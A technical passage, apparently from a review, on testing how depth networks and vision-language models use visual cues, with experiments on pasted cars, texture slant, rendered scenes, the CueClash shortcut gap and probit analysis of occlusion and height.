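RichardWebster and colleagues plotted curves for photographs in which each point is the share of 1,000 classes that the network still recognised. They spaced the levels of alteration more closely near the unaltered image and smoothed the results with a moving average instead of fitting a formula. They also introduced randomness into AlexNet by switching off half of the units in two of its later layers. Five such runs mostly gave similar curves, but two runs could differ by up to 16.5 percentage points at a single level.

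One experiment tested five networks on shrunken versions of 40 rendered objects. Each network had to match a shrunken object to either its original or a different object, and its choice was the image that produced activity in the last feature layer more similar to that of the shrunken object. At 20% of the original size, the objects' structure was still clearly visible, but accuracy had dropped to about 60% or less for all five networks. With only 40 objects, 60% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

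In a face-recognition study by Richard Webster and colleagues, the curves reversed the ranking of two programs, FaceNet and OpenFace. Their developers described both as implementations of the same method from Google. On a standard set of face photographs, FaceNet's reported accuracy was 99.2% and OpenFace's was 92.9%. But when the researchers altered the faces step by step, FaceNet usually failed much earlier. This led them to compare the programs' code and training data. They found that FaceNet's training set left out difficult images, such as partly hidden faces, and considered this the most likely cause. The programs also differed in architecture and in how they aligned faces, so the curves alone did not identify the cause.

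### Two rules for distance

Depth estimation suits this method well because geometry predicts what the curves should look like. In a simple camera, light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through a small opening to the image. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ and its image of height $h$ at focal length $f$ therefore form similar triangles, so $h/f = H/Z$ and

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

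A network that uses this rule needs the object's real size. This is feasible on roads because most objects there are cars, trucks and pedestrians of fairly standard sizes.

The second rule uses the point where the object touches the ground. If the camera is level and stands at height $Y$ above a flat road, this point is $Y$ below the camera and appears at a distance $y$ below the horizon in the image. By the same geometry, $y/f = Y/Z$ and

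$$Z = \frac{fY}{y}$$

This rule works for objects of any size that stand on the ground, but it depends on the camera's height and the position of the horizon.

A camera with a focal length of 700 pixels is 1.8 metres above the road, facing a car 1.5 metres tall. At a distance of 21 metres, the car is 50 pixels tall in the image and its wheels meet the road 60 pixels below the horizon. At 42 metres, these values halve to 25 and 30 pixels. In such scenes, judging distance by the car's height in the image always gives the same answer as judging it by where the wheels meet the road.

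### Cars pasted into road scenes

To separate the rules, van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth, a network trained to estimate depth using pairs of images from two side-by-side cameras. The images came from KITTI, a collection of road scenes filmed from a car. The researchers expected only size and height to matter, partly because the images are too coarse for texture density or focus blur to be useful and the distances are too short for haze.

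The researchers cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into other KITTI images in plausible places, such as an empty lane to the left. A car at its original size and position had a relative distance $k$ of 1.0, which they raised to 3.0 in steps of 0.1. To simulate each distance, they divided both the car's size and the distance between its wheels and the horizon by $k$. They made both changes in one series and only one change in each of two others. In the series that changed only vertical position, a car at $k = 3$ keeps its original size, but its wheels are a third as far below the horizon.

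They calculated the network's estimate by averaging the depth map over a flat area around the headlights or tail lights. Averaging over the whole car could have misled them, because the network might infer the car's length from its apparent size.

| What changes | Distance indicated by size | Distance indicated by height | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and height | $k$ | $k$ | Close to $k$ |
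| Height only | 1 | $k$ | Slightly above $k$, more variable |
| Size only | $k$ | 1 | No change |

MonoDepth thus relied mainly on height. Averaging the two cues would have given estimates between 1 and $k$ in the height-only series, but the estimates were slightly above $k$. The size-only series is also evidence against a rule that averages the cues when they nearly agree and ignores one when they differ widely. Van Dijk and de Croon report no response to size at all, even though this series included conflicts of only 10 or 20%. The greater variability in the height-only series suggests that a car of the wrong size interferes somewhat with the network's estimates, even though the network doesn't use size to judge distance.

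### The horizon and the point of contact

A network that uses height needs to locate the horizon, which moves in the image when the camera tilts. MonoDepth could locate the horizon in each image or use a fixed position. Van Dijk and de Croon compared the true horizon with the one implied by the network's depth map, which they found by extending the estimated road surface to infinite distance. If the network located the horizon in each image, the implied horizon would move one pixel for every pixel the true horizon moved, a slope of 1, whereas with a fixed position it would not move at all, a slope of 0.

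In unaltered KITTI images, where bumps and hills move the horizon by up to about 10 pixels either way, the slope was 0.60. When the researchers cropped images at seven heights to imitate camera tilts of up to 2 or 3 degrees, the slope was 0.71. The network therefore corrects for most, but not all, of a tilt.

In the example above, suppose the camera tilts upwards, which moves the whole scene down by 10 pixels. With a slope of 0.71, the network moves its estimate of the horizon down by only 7.1 pixels. The wheels of the car at 42 metres then seem to be 32.9 pixels below the horizon instead of 30, and the second rule gives a distance of 38 metres. Van Dijk and de Croon confirmed that tilts change MonoDepth's distance estimates for obstacles. Sideways rotation of the camera produced a similar error.

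The second rule should also work for objects that were not in the network's training data, but a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road were mostly indistinguishable from the road surface in the depth map. When the researchers drew a shadow under them, the network detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors. Cars in KITTI nearly always have a dark shadow underneath, which gives them a strong lower edge.

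Removing parts of a car confirmed that this edge matters. With only its bottom and side edges left, the car appeared almost complete in the depth map. When the bottom edge was missing, the network detected two thin objects where the car's sides were. The network even detected a plain black triangle as an obstacle, and its estimate of the distance seemed to depend on the triangle's lowest point.

### A heatmap study of the same question

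Hu and colleagues made heatmaps for four other depth networks and suspected that these networks judge distance by the sizes of the objects they recognise. The heatmaps could not test this conjecture, since they don't separate an object's size from its height in the image. The results with pasted cars contradict it for MonoDepth, but may not apply to the other four networks.

In almost every road scene, the maps highlighted the area around the vanishing point, where the edges of the road converge. Van Dijk and de Croon had not set out to examine this area. Hu and colleagues offered two explanations. Training may give distant areas more weight because errors in metres tend to be larger there, or the networks may use the vanishing point to work out the geometry of the scene. On a flat road, the vanishing point lies on the horizon, so the second explanation fits a network that estimates distance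 from height. The tilt experiment measures how closely one network's depth map follows the horizon.

Unlike the pasted cars, the heatmaps also show which pixels are enough for a rough estimate, though keeping only 36% of the pixels in indoor scenes raised the error from 0.56 to 0.76.

### Newer depth networks

Van Dijk and de Croon warned that their results came from one network and one dataset. More recent tests give only indirect evidence about whether newer networks also rely more on height than on size.

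*Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) tests how networks' distance estimates change when software enlarges the middle of a photograph. Doubling the scale doubles $h$, $y$ and the effective focal length $f$, so the correct distance stays the same under either rule. A network that doesn't account for the change in $f$ will place everything closer. The paper scores this error, and networks whose estimates stay the same score near 0. On objects of familiar size, the small version of Depth Anything V2 scored 1.07 and Depth Pro 0.38. On plain surfaces, they scored 1.01 and 0.36. Two networks that received the true camera settings scored close to 0, while even the largest network tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.50. Newer networks can still misjudge distance when they lack information about the camera. But zooming changes size and height together, so this test doesn't show which one the networks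 use.

Some evidence suggests that objects help newer networks judge the scale of a scene. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) compares photographs of the same table with and without objects on it. In most of 11 networks, adding objects made the estimated overall scale of the background more accurate, although the background had not changed. Familiar size could explain this, but so could the edges, shadows and points of contact that the objects added. The evidence comes from only six scenes.

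*DepthCues* (2024) instead probes the internal states of large vision models to test which human depth cues they represent. Depth Anything V2 did best overall, but MiDaS, another specialised depth network, did worse than several models trained without any depth information. As with shape and texture, a network can represent a cue without using it, so the pasted-car experiment would still have to be repeated on these networks to find out which cues they use.

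Apparent size affects how some VLMs judge depth. In *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), VLMs judge the depth of two objects as the farther one grows in steps and the nearer one shrinks, until the farther object is three times as large as the nearer one. Models that relied on size became clearly less accurate as the sizes changed. Because both sizes change at once, the test cannot separate the effect of enlarging the farther object from that of shrinking the nearer one.

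### Slant from texture

A graded stimulus can also reveal that a model's answers are not graded. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to estimate the slant of surfaces covered with polka dots. Each image shows two flat surfaces that meet in a fold pointing towards the viewer (convex) or away (concave). The images have no shading, colour or outline, so only the distortion of the dots indicates the slant. The researchers combined ten slants, ten fields of view and both kinds of fold. The VLMs had to answer with an angle from −90° (the deepest concave fold) to 90° (the sharpest convex fold).

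People underestimate such slants, perceiving only about 56% of the true angle with regular dots, but their estimates rise with the slant. The VLMs' answers clustered at a few values, most often 0° and ±45°. In a test of 12 recent models on 400 images, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45° for 301 images and a version of Qwen3.6 answered 0° for 274. GPT models gave more varied answers, but their errors were large. The true slant explained at most 16% of the variation in any model's answers, and 4% on average. Rewording the prompt, giving hints about the dots and adding four solved examples made no consistent difference.

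The clustering is stronger evidence that the answers ignore the slant than the low percentages, which alone would not prove it. A model that got every angle right but guessed whether the fold was convex or concave would also score close to zero, because it would often get the sign wrong. None of the 12 models did much better than chance at telling convex from concave.

Zhang and colleagues argue that information about slant reaches the language model but its answers don't reflect it. They trained probes on the image data that three VLMs pass to their language models, and the probes explained 83 to 89% of the variation in slant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because convex and concave slants have opposite signs. A probe that detected only whether a fold was convex or concave, and always gave the average slant for that kind, would explain about 93% in this design.

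A different probe gives better support. It predicted the optical slant, the unsigned setting that controls the dots' distortion, and explained 99% of its variation in Qwen2.5-VL. After the same VLM was trained on 2,000 similar images, its average error fell from 48.3° to 4.7°. It gave 171 different answers to the 400 test images instead of 3, although the answers still clustered somewhat.

### Noise in one frequency band

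Thresholds can also show which level of detail a classifier needs. Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image. Broad shapes contain mostly low frequencies, and fine fur contains high ones. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 people and 76 networks by adding noise to one band of frequencies at a time.

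They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 20%. They then added noise at four strengths in seven frequency bands, each one octave wide (the highest frequency in a band is twice the lowest). For each band, the threshold was the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. A low threshold means that even weak noise greatly reduces accuracy, so the person or network depends on that band.

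The researchers fitted a bell curve to the sensitivities across the bands and measured its width at half its height. The width was 1.00 octave for people, while the networks ranged from 2.30 octaves in a vision transformer to 5.98 in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at very low or very high frequencies therefore harmed the networks but hardly affected people.

These widths are approximate, although they are reported with decimals. The analysis sorted the thresholds into only five levels, and since each band of noise is an octave wide, the test could hardly have detected a much narrower human range. Subramanian and colleagues also note that, in people, removing frequencies from an image gives different results than adding noise at those frequencies.

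Networks with narrower ranges tended to have a higher shape bias, and the width of the range explained 29% of the differences in shape bias between networks. The researchers suggest that narrowing the range might make networks more robust. But in their own experiments, as adversarial training made ResNet-50 more resistant to adversarial images, its range became wider.

### What a single series leaves out

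Changing one cue while holding the others at a single value cannot reveal an interaction. If a model follows the smooth AND rule, $ab$, varying $a$ with $b$ fixed at 1 produces the same curve as it would for a model that uses only $a$. With $b$ fixed at 0, the curve is flat.

MonoDepth's flat response to size has the same limitation, because the point where the car met the road was visible throughout that series. If a wall hid the wheels, the network would lose its main cue and might use size instead.

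Together, the three series give some information about interactions. For any value of $k$, the original car, the two cars with one change and the car with both changes form a small factorial design. Shrinking the car had no effect at the original height. At the greater height, it lowered the estimate from slightly above $k$ to close to $k$. This is a small interaction that the size-only series could not have revealed. The size rule predicts a change in the opposite direction, because a smaller car should seem farther away.

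Adding noise to one frequency band at a time can also hide an interaction if the network can classify an image from either coarse or fine detail alone. Adding noise to both bands at once would reveal the interaction.

The effect of a cue can also depend on which other cues are present. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering*, adding linear perspective helped VLMs order objects by depth with most combinations of other cues, but not with height and focus blur, or with height and colour saturation. Testing every combination takes many more images. The three series by van Dijk and de Croon need 61 versions of each car, while testing all 21 sizes at all 21 heights would need 441.

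## Rendered scenes with known geometry

A renderer is a program that computes an image from a description of a three-dimensional scene. Van Dijk and de Croon cut their cars out of photographs, so each pasted car kept the viewpoint and lighting of its original picture. In a rendered scene, a researcher can move, enlarge or rotate a car, and the renderer recalculates its outline, shading and shadow.

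Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, write the rendered image $I$ as a function of five groups of settings:

$$I = R(V, T, B, C, L)$$

Here $V$ describes the object's geometry, $T$ its surface textures, $B$ the background, $C$ the camera and $L$ the lighting. Six more numbers give the object's pose, three for position and three for rotation. The researcher can change any of these settings and keep the rest fixed. The settings also determine the correct answer to questions such as which of two objects is closer, so nobody has to measure the scene or label the picture.

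Changing one scene setting can change several visual cues at once. Moving a car along a flat road changes both its apparent size and its height in the frame, so to separate these cues the researcher also has to change the car's real size or lift it off the road.

### Poses, textures and faces

Alcorn and colleagues rendered 30 objects, including a school bus and a traffic light, in random poses against a plain background. The classifier Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of the poses for the median object. Many of these poses turned the object upside down or placed it far from the camera, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary photographs. But turning an object as little as 8 to 10 degrees from a pose the classifier recognised could also cause an error.

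Rendering can control the training images too. Xu, Garrod and colleagues, in *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, generated 25 million pictures of 2,000 artificial faces. If the training pictures showed a face turned only to one side, a network was much worse at identifying it from the front or the other side. If the training angles were spread across the range, accuracy fell only slightly at angles between or just beyond them.

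In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) tested shape against texture by wrapping animal skins around objects such as mugs and teapots, without texturing the background. On images that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly, the new skins reduced accuracy by 90 to 95%. The network's answers usually matched the skin better than the object, so texture can outweigh shape even when it covers only the object.

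*PUG* (2023) used a video-game engine to make rendered images more realistic. One of its datasets crosses 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, which gives 215,040 images. Another varies one property at a time. A ResNet-50 that scored 81.5% on ImageNet photographs scored only 13.6% on renders with varied lighting. Some of that loss may come from the rendering, so a fairer comparison is with the 35.7% it scored on renders with varied object size.

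*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied software that classifies faces as male or female. Such software made the most errors on dark-skinned women in photographs of members of parliament, but hair length was correlated with skin colour there. The researchers therefore generated sets of eight similar faces that combined two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. Skin tone had no consistent effect on errors for these faces, while the software misclassified women more often if their hair was shorter.

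Balakrishnan and colleagues used faces from a generative network, which offers less control than a renderer. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers reduced this effect and asked people to label every image, so the "true" gender was a human judgement rather than a known setting.

More recent work applies the approach to scenes with several objects. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) swaps, deletes, moves, resizes or lifts objects, and keeps an altered scene only if the overlap between its silhouette and the original's falls within set limits. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) draws on the work of the statisticians Ronald Fisher and George Box on experimental design.

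### Five relations and their two-dimensional cues

*CueClash* uses rendered scenes to test whether VLMs judge spatial relations from the layout of the scene or from the flat picture. Each scene contains four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor. Every object has its own colour, so a statement can identify it. Size does not depend on shape, so familiar size gives no information. The VLM receives the picture and a statement about one of five relations, and answers true or false.

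| Relation | True in the scene if | Cue in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | the first object's centre is nearer the camera | the first object covers more pixels |
| Taller | the first object is taller | the first object's image is taller |
| Touching | the surfaces are less than 0.02 units apart | the visible parts are within 3 pixels of each other |
| Between | from each outer object, the middle one is at most 10° off the line to the other | the same test on the centres of the visible areas, with a limit of 20° |
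| Fits | the gap on the floor is at least as wide as the object | the gap in the picture is at least as wide as the object's image |

The benchmark leaves out borderline cases. For "fits", the gap must be at least 1.2 times the object's width or at most 0.8 times.

When the software placed objects at random in scenes of medium difficulty, the cues for the last four relations were correct for 82 to 99% of possible statements, so a VLM could score well without working out the layout. To prevent this, the software builds additional scenes in which the cue is wrong, for example by hiding the point where two objects touch. It continues until each of the four combinations of true or false statement and correct or wrong cue makes up a quarter of the total. A VLM that only follows the cue then scores 50%, the same as guessing. Each of the three difficulty levels has 600 statements, 120 per relation.

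### The shortcut gap

The shortcut gap, $g = a_R - a_W$, is a VLM's accuracy when the cue is right ($a_R$) minus its accuracy when the cue is wrong ($a_W$).

When the cue is right, every correct answer agrees with it, so the rate of agreement is $a_R$. When the cue is wrong, every incorrect answer agrees with it, because there are only two possible answers, and the rate is $1 - a_W$. Each case makes up half of the statements, so the overall agreement is

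$$\tfrac{1}{2}a_R + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a_W) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}g$$

With $g$ in percentage points, this is $50 + g/2$ percent. On the medium level, GPT-5.5 was right on 96% of statements with a correct cue and 61% of those with a wrong cue, so its gap is 35 points and its answers agree with the cue 67.5% of the time. The gap can't be inferred from its overall accuracy of 78.5%, because a VLM that was right on 78.5% of each half would have the same accuracy and no gap.

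### A cube that looks too wide

In one scene, the question is whether a pink cube would fit between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60, so the cube appears more than twice as wide as the gap. On the floor, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit easily.

The picture is misleading because its scale varies. The cube takes up about 118 pixels per unit of width (132/1.12), but the gap takes up only about 32 (60/1.85). The cube is nearer the camera, and the camera views the gap at a slant, which makes it look narrower still. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit, but they answered that it would when they also received a map of the scene from above.

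### How far three VLMs follow the picture

The table gives the results for the medium level, with the VLMs set to low reasoning effort. Gaps are in percentage points.

| VLM | Accuracy | Gap, all relations | Gap without "between" and "touching" | Gap for "fits" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 21 | 12 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 35 | 27 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7% | 25 | 21 | 45 |

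The overall gaps at the three levels range from 18 to 37 points, or from 7 to 29 without "between" and "touching". There are good reasons to leave these two out. False "between" statements with a wrong cue are all close to the borderline, so they may be harder regardless of the cue. In every "touching" statement with a wrong cue, one object hides part of another, so the picture may not contain enough information to answer.

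Opus 5.5 recognised only 10% of contacts hidden behind a third object. When the prompt stated which borderline cases the benchmark leaves out, the model recognised 83%. It could infer from this statement that objects that look close together are probably touching, although the statement added no information about the scene itself.

For "closer", the gap was between −2 and 0 points, so the three VLMs did not appear to judge distance by the number of pixels an object covers. They may still have used the object's height in the frame, the main cue for MonoDepth. In these scenes the lower object was always the closer one, so the main test can't separate height from true distance. A small extra test included some objects on pedestals. In the 16 cases where height was misleading, two of the VLMs got all 16 right and the third got 15.

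With more reasoning, Opus 5.5's gap for "fits" fell from 32 to 10 points, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on "fits" statements with a wrong cue rose from 33% to 57%. These VLMs can therefore do better than they did at low effort.

### Changing the form of the input

A VLM might fail on "fits" because it misjudges the picture, cannot turn what it sees into a layout, or doesn't understand what fitting requires. *CueClash* separates these explanations by describing the same scenes in other ways. One description gives pixel measurements as text, such as each object's outline box and the point where the object meets the floor. A second adds each object's distance from the camera. A third gives the objects' positions and sizes on the floor. The table shows the resulting gaps for "fits" on the medium level.

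| Input | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 32 | 65 | 45 |
| Picture and pixel measurements | 15 | 68 | 42 |
| Pixel measurements only | −3 | 42 | 18 |
| Picture, pixel measurements and distances | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| Floor coordinates only | 0 | 0 | −2 |

When the text gave floor coordinates and a numerical definition of each relation, the three VLMs answered 99 to 100% of all statements correctly and had almost no gap. They can therefore apply the relations to a known layout, but they have difficulty working out that layout from a picture.

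The other rows suggest that this difficulty differs between the VLMs. GPT-5.5 improved little until it received the distances, whereas Opus 5.5 improved a lot with pixel measurements alone. For Gemini, removing the picture helped about as much as adding distances, as if the picture had interfered with its use of the measurements. Each gap is based on only 120 statements and is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so small differences in the table mean little.

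A conventional program judged the same statements from the text, to check that the text contained enough information. Given pixel measurements and distances, the program was right on 97% of "fits" statements and all "between" statements. The VLMs still had gaps of 28 to 37 points for "between" with this input, partly because they use the word more loosely than the benchmark does. They also failed to convert pixel positions into floor positions. When GPT-5.5 was given the exact rule and the pixels where the objects meet the floor, 99.2% of its answers matched those from applying the rule directly to the pixels.

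Floor coordinates are also more precise than any estimate a VLM could make from a picture, so success with exact coordinates doesn't guarantee success with estimated ones, though small errors matter less when borderline cases are left out.

### Maps drawn from the picture

The VLMs also drew each scene from above, using only the picture. Their maps mostly put the objects in the right order of distance but made the scene too shallow. To measure this, *CueClash* divides the objects' spread in depth by their spread in width and takes the ratio of the result to that of the true layout, so 1 means no distortion. Reading positions straight off the picture, as if it were a map, gives 0.61 on the medium level.

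If a VLM's map has the ratio $m$ and the direct copy of the picture has the ratio $c$, the constancy index is

$$\frac{\ln(m/c)}{\ln(1/c)}$$

The index is 0 for a copy of the picture and 1 for a map with the true proportions. A map with a ratio of 0.83 has an index of $\ln(0.83/0.61)/\ln(1/0.61)$, or about 0.62, so it corrects more than half of the distortion. The median index was 0.60 for Opus 5.5, 0.07 for Gemini and −0.01 for GPT-5.5. People viewing real scenes score about 0.5, as estimated from a graph in an earlier study, but nobody has tested people on these pictures.

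Errors in a VLM's map barely predicted which "fits" statements with a wrong cue it would misjudge, even though shallow maps would explain why gaps look too narrow to it. The maps and the answers may be separate outputs that both follow the image too closely.

### A gap without a shortcut

A shortcut gap doesn't prove that a VLM uses the cue. *CueClash* cautions that an observer who reconstructs the layout faithfully but with some noise would also show a gap if statements with a wrong cue were harder for other reasons. For example, such an observer might be right on 95% of easy statements and 75% of hard ones. If 10% of the statements with a correct cue and 90% of those with a wrong cue are hard, the accuracies are 93% and 77%, a gap of 16 points even though the observer never used the cue.

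The study adjusted the gaps for differences in difficulty, such as how close a statement is to the borderline and how much of an object is hidden. After the adjustment, the gaps for "fits" on the medium level were still 24 points for Opus 5.5, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Gemini. Kinds of difficulty that the adjustment didn't include could still contribute to these gaps.

An observer who only partly corrects for perspective would also show an accuracy gap. The study tested this with a program that adjusts widths for distance but ignores slant. On the medium level, the program was right on 93% of the "fits" statements in which an object looks narrow enough but is too wide. It was right on only 3% of those in which an object looks too wide but fits, because the space in those scenes usually runs along the line of sight. Its accuracy gap for "fits" ranged from 42 to 53 points across the three levels,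 even though it never compared raw pixel widths.

Accuracy on each kind of misleading statement is therefore more informative than the gap alone. GPT-5.5 was right on 47% of the first kind, compared with the program's 93%, so it seems not to adjust widths properly for distance. Opus 5.5 was right on 83% of the first kind but 53% of the second, so slant was probably its greater problem.

### From renders to photographs

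The main doubt about all these experiments is whether their results hold for photographs. Rendered objects may have unusual surfaces, and simple solids on an empty floor lack most of the cues a VLM could use in a real room. *PUG* describes a trade-off between realism and control. A photograph is realistic, but nobody can change its lighting or an object's pose while keeping everything else the same.

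Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 recognised 83.23% of their rendered objects in ordinary views, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. The higher figure is partly a result of selection, because they had chosen the best 30 of about 100 objects, in part by how well the classifier recognised them.

Leclerc and colleagues compared renders with photographs more directly. For each of several objects, they picked five renders that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, then recreated each scene in a real room and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Unrelated results would have agreed in about 50% of cases. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to reproduce. This is good evidence that individual failures carry over from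 renders to photographs, at least for one network in one room, but it doesn't show that a network combines cues in the same way in both kinds of image.

*CueClash* looked for shortcut gaps in CV-Bench, an existing set of questions about indoor and street photographs and some synthetic indoor scenes. In one task, the model judges which of two marked objects is closer to the camera, and the cue is which object's outline box reaches lower in the frame. In the other, it judges which of two objects is closer to a third, and the cue is which one is nearer to the third in the picture. Each task has 600 images, and the cue is wrong in 88 images in the first task and 119 in the second.

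| VLM | Accuracy, closer to camera | Gap | Accuracy, closer to third object | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.2% | 10 | 95.3% | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 18 | 90.3% | 48 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.7% | 22 | 91.7% | 28 |

On the first task, the gaps are 10 to 22 points. The VLMs make few errors on ordinary images, and 60 to 82% of their errors come from the 15% of images with a misleading cue. The gaps are upper limits on the cue's influence because the study did not adjust for difficulty. A photograph in which the lower object is farther away may also be confusing for other reasons.

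This check does not cover "fits", the relation with the clearest result in the rendered scenes. A comparable test would need photographs with measured distances and sizes, in which the cue is wrong as often as it is right.

The rendered and photographic results also differ on height in the frame. In rendered scenes with objects on pedestals, misleading height caused almost no errors, but in photographs the VLMs did worse when the lower object was farther away. The study suggests that it may be hard to see in photographs what the two objects are standing on. Hiding the pedestals or the floor beneath them in rendered scenes could test this.

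## Factorial experiments on vision-language models

When misleading height in the frame causes a VLM to make mistakes, the VLM may be using height alone or weighing it against other cues. A factorial design can help distinguish these cases because it varies several cues in the same set of images. Balakrishnan and colleagues crossed skin tone with hair length to study face classifiers. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* similarly crosses depth cues to study VLMs.

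### Size, height and occlusion

Each image shows two overlapping shapes, and the VLM has to judge whether one is in front of or behind the other. Where the outlines meet, the front shape's outline continues and the other stops. This occlusion is the only reliable cue. The shapes also differ in size and in height in the frame, but the 400 scenes balance both properties, so neither predicts which shape is in front. Each scene has a twin with the same layout in which the two shapes trade places, which reverses the correct answer. Each of the resulting 800 images gets one question about "in front of" and one about "behind", for a total of 1,600 prompts.

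In another set of images in the same study, the front shape is always drawn larger. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right on 84% of the overlapping scenes in that set but on only 52% of the prompts in the balanced set. InternVL3-8B was right on 91% and 64%, respectively. Much of the models' success on the unbalanced images could therefore come from choosing the larger shape.

The next table covers seven small open VLMs and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, all answering without written reasoning. The study reports the first two columns of percentages, and the other four are calculated from those two.

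| VLM | Correct | Chose the lower shape | Correct, front shape lower | Correct, front shape higher | Effect of occlusion | Effect of height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.4 | 96.2 | 98.6 | 6.2 | 5 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.4 | 95.6 | 99.0 | 7.8 | 7 | 91 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.6 | 93.8 | 99.4 | 11.8 | 11 | 88 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.7 | 84.9 | 98.6 | 28.8 | 27 | 70 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 59.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 | 46.9 | 19 | 25 |
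| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 62.2 | 91.1 | 66.7 | 58 | 24 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 88.2 | 57.2 | 95.4 | 81.0 | 76 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.3 | 52.7 | 99.0 | 93.6 | 93 | 5 |

Let $A$ be the percentage of correct answers and $L$ the percentage that name the lower shape as the closer one. In half of the prompts the front shape is lower, and choosing the lower shape is correct. In the other half it is wrong. The accuracies in the two halves are therefore

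$$A + L - 50 \quad\text{and}\quad A - L + 50$$

For Qwen3-VL-8B, this gives 78.9 + 62.2 − 50 = 91.1% when height agrees with occlusion and 66.7% when it does not.

The main effect of occlusion is how much more often the VLM places a shape in front when it is in front than when it is behind. In a balanced design this equals $2A - 100$, or 58 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B. The main effect of height is $2L - 100$, or 24 points.

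Four of the seven small VLMs chose the lower shape on 85 to 96% of the prompts and were wrong most or nearly all of the time when the front shape was higher. Molmo-7B-D and Qwen3-VL-8B relied mostly on occlusion, although misleading height still reduced both models' accuracy. Phi-3.5-Vision responded only weakly to either cue. Despite its size, InternVL3.5-38B scored only 64.2% and also chose the lower shape 85% of the time.

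### The probit fit and the average marginal effect

The study estimates the effects with a probit regression on occlusion, height and size. Let $o$, $h$ and $s$ be +1 if the cue indicates that the shape named in the question is in front and −1 if it indicates the opposite. The probability that the VLM places this shape in front is then

$$p = \Phi(\beta_0 + \beta_O\,o + \beta_H\,h + \beta_S\,s)$$

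The study converts the coefficients into average marginal effects, which are easier to read. A cue's average marginal effect is the difference in fitted probability, in percentage points, between the cue pointing one way and the other, with each prompt's other cues left as they are, averaged over all prompts.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the fit gives 56.5 points for occlusion and 26.0 for height, close to the 58 and 24 in the table. The fit excludes a few prompts for which the VLM's later written reasoning contained no clear relation. In a balanced design, regression and subtraction therefore give nearly the same result.

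With one term per cue, this regression presupposes that the cues add on the probit scale. Adding a product term such as $oh$ would reveal little for these images. Suppose the VLM's choice depends only on the layout, so that it reverses its answer when the two shapes trade places. If Qwen3-VL-8B places a shape in front with a probability of 0.911 when both cues favour it, the probability must be 0.089 when both cues count against it. When the cues disagree, the probabilities are 0.667 if occlusion favours the shape and 0.333 if height does. The contrast is

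$$0.911 - 0.667 - 0.333 + 0.089 = 0$$

This result follows from symmetry under any combination rule. A nonzero contrast would mean that the answer depended on which shape the question named.

Two different rules would produce exactly these four probabilities. A VLM could add the cues on the probit scale, with weights of about 0.89 for occlusion and 0.46 for height. It could also use at most one cue per image, following occlusion on 57.8% of the images, following height on 24.4% and guessing on the rest. Under this second rule, the VLM would be right on 57.8 + 24.4 + 8.9 = 91.1% of the images when the cues agree and on 57.8 + 8.9 = 66.7% when they disagree.

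Including size as a third cue allows a stricter test. Three cues give eight combinations, which symmetry reduces to four independent probabilities. The probit model has three weights, which leaves one degree of freedom for testing it. A VLM that adds cues on the probit scale would usually show a three-way interaction in its probabilities, while one that switches between cues at random would not. The published effects average over the size conditions, but the individual answers are public, so anyone can run this test.

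The strongest current models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon, made no mistakes on a sample of 150 prompts from the balanced set, on either the original images or their twins, so height and size had no visible effect on their answers. This shows that clear occlusion outweighs the other two cues, but not how these models would combine the cues if the occlusion were hard to see. The study also has a harder set with thin overlaps, low contrast and blur, on which six commercial models scored between 60 and 97%. Sorting the errors on such images by which shape is lower and which is larger could show what the models rely on instead.

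### Written reasoning changes the weights

The study also had the VLMs reason in writing before they answered. This reduced the effect of height in all 13 open VLMs tested, by 6 to 54 percentage points in the seven small ones. To find where the change occurs, the study fitted the same regression to the last spatial relation that each VLM wrote before its conclusion. Two other language models extracted these relations from the text. The next table gives the average marginal effects for prompts with such a relation.

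| VLM | Height: direct answer | Height: written relation | Height: final answer | Occlusion: direct answer | Occlusion: written relation | Occlusion: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
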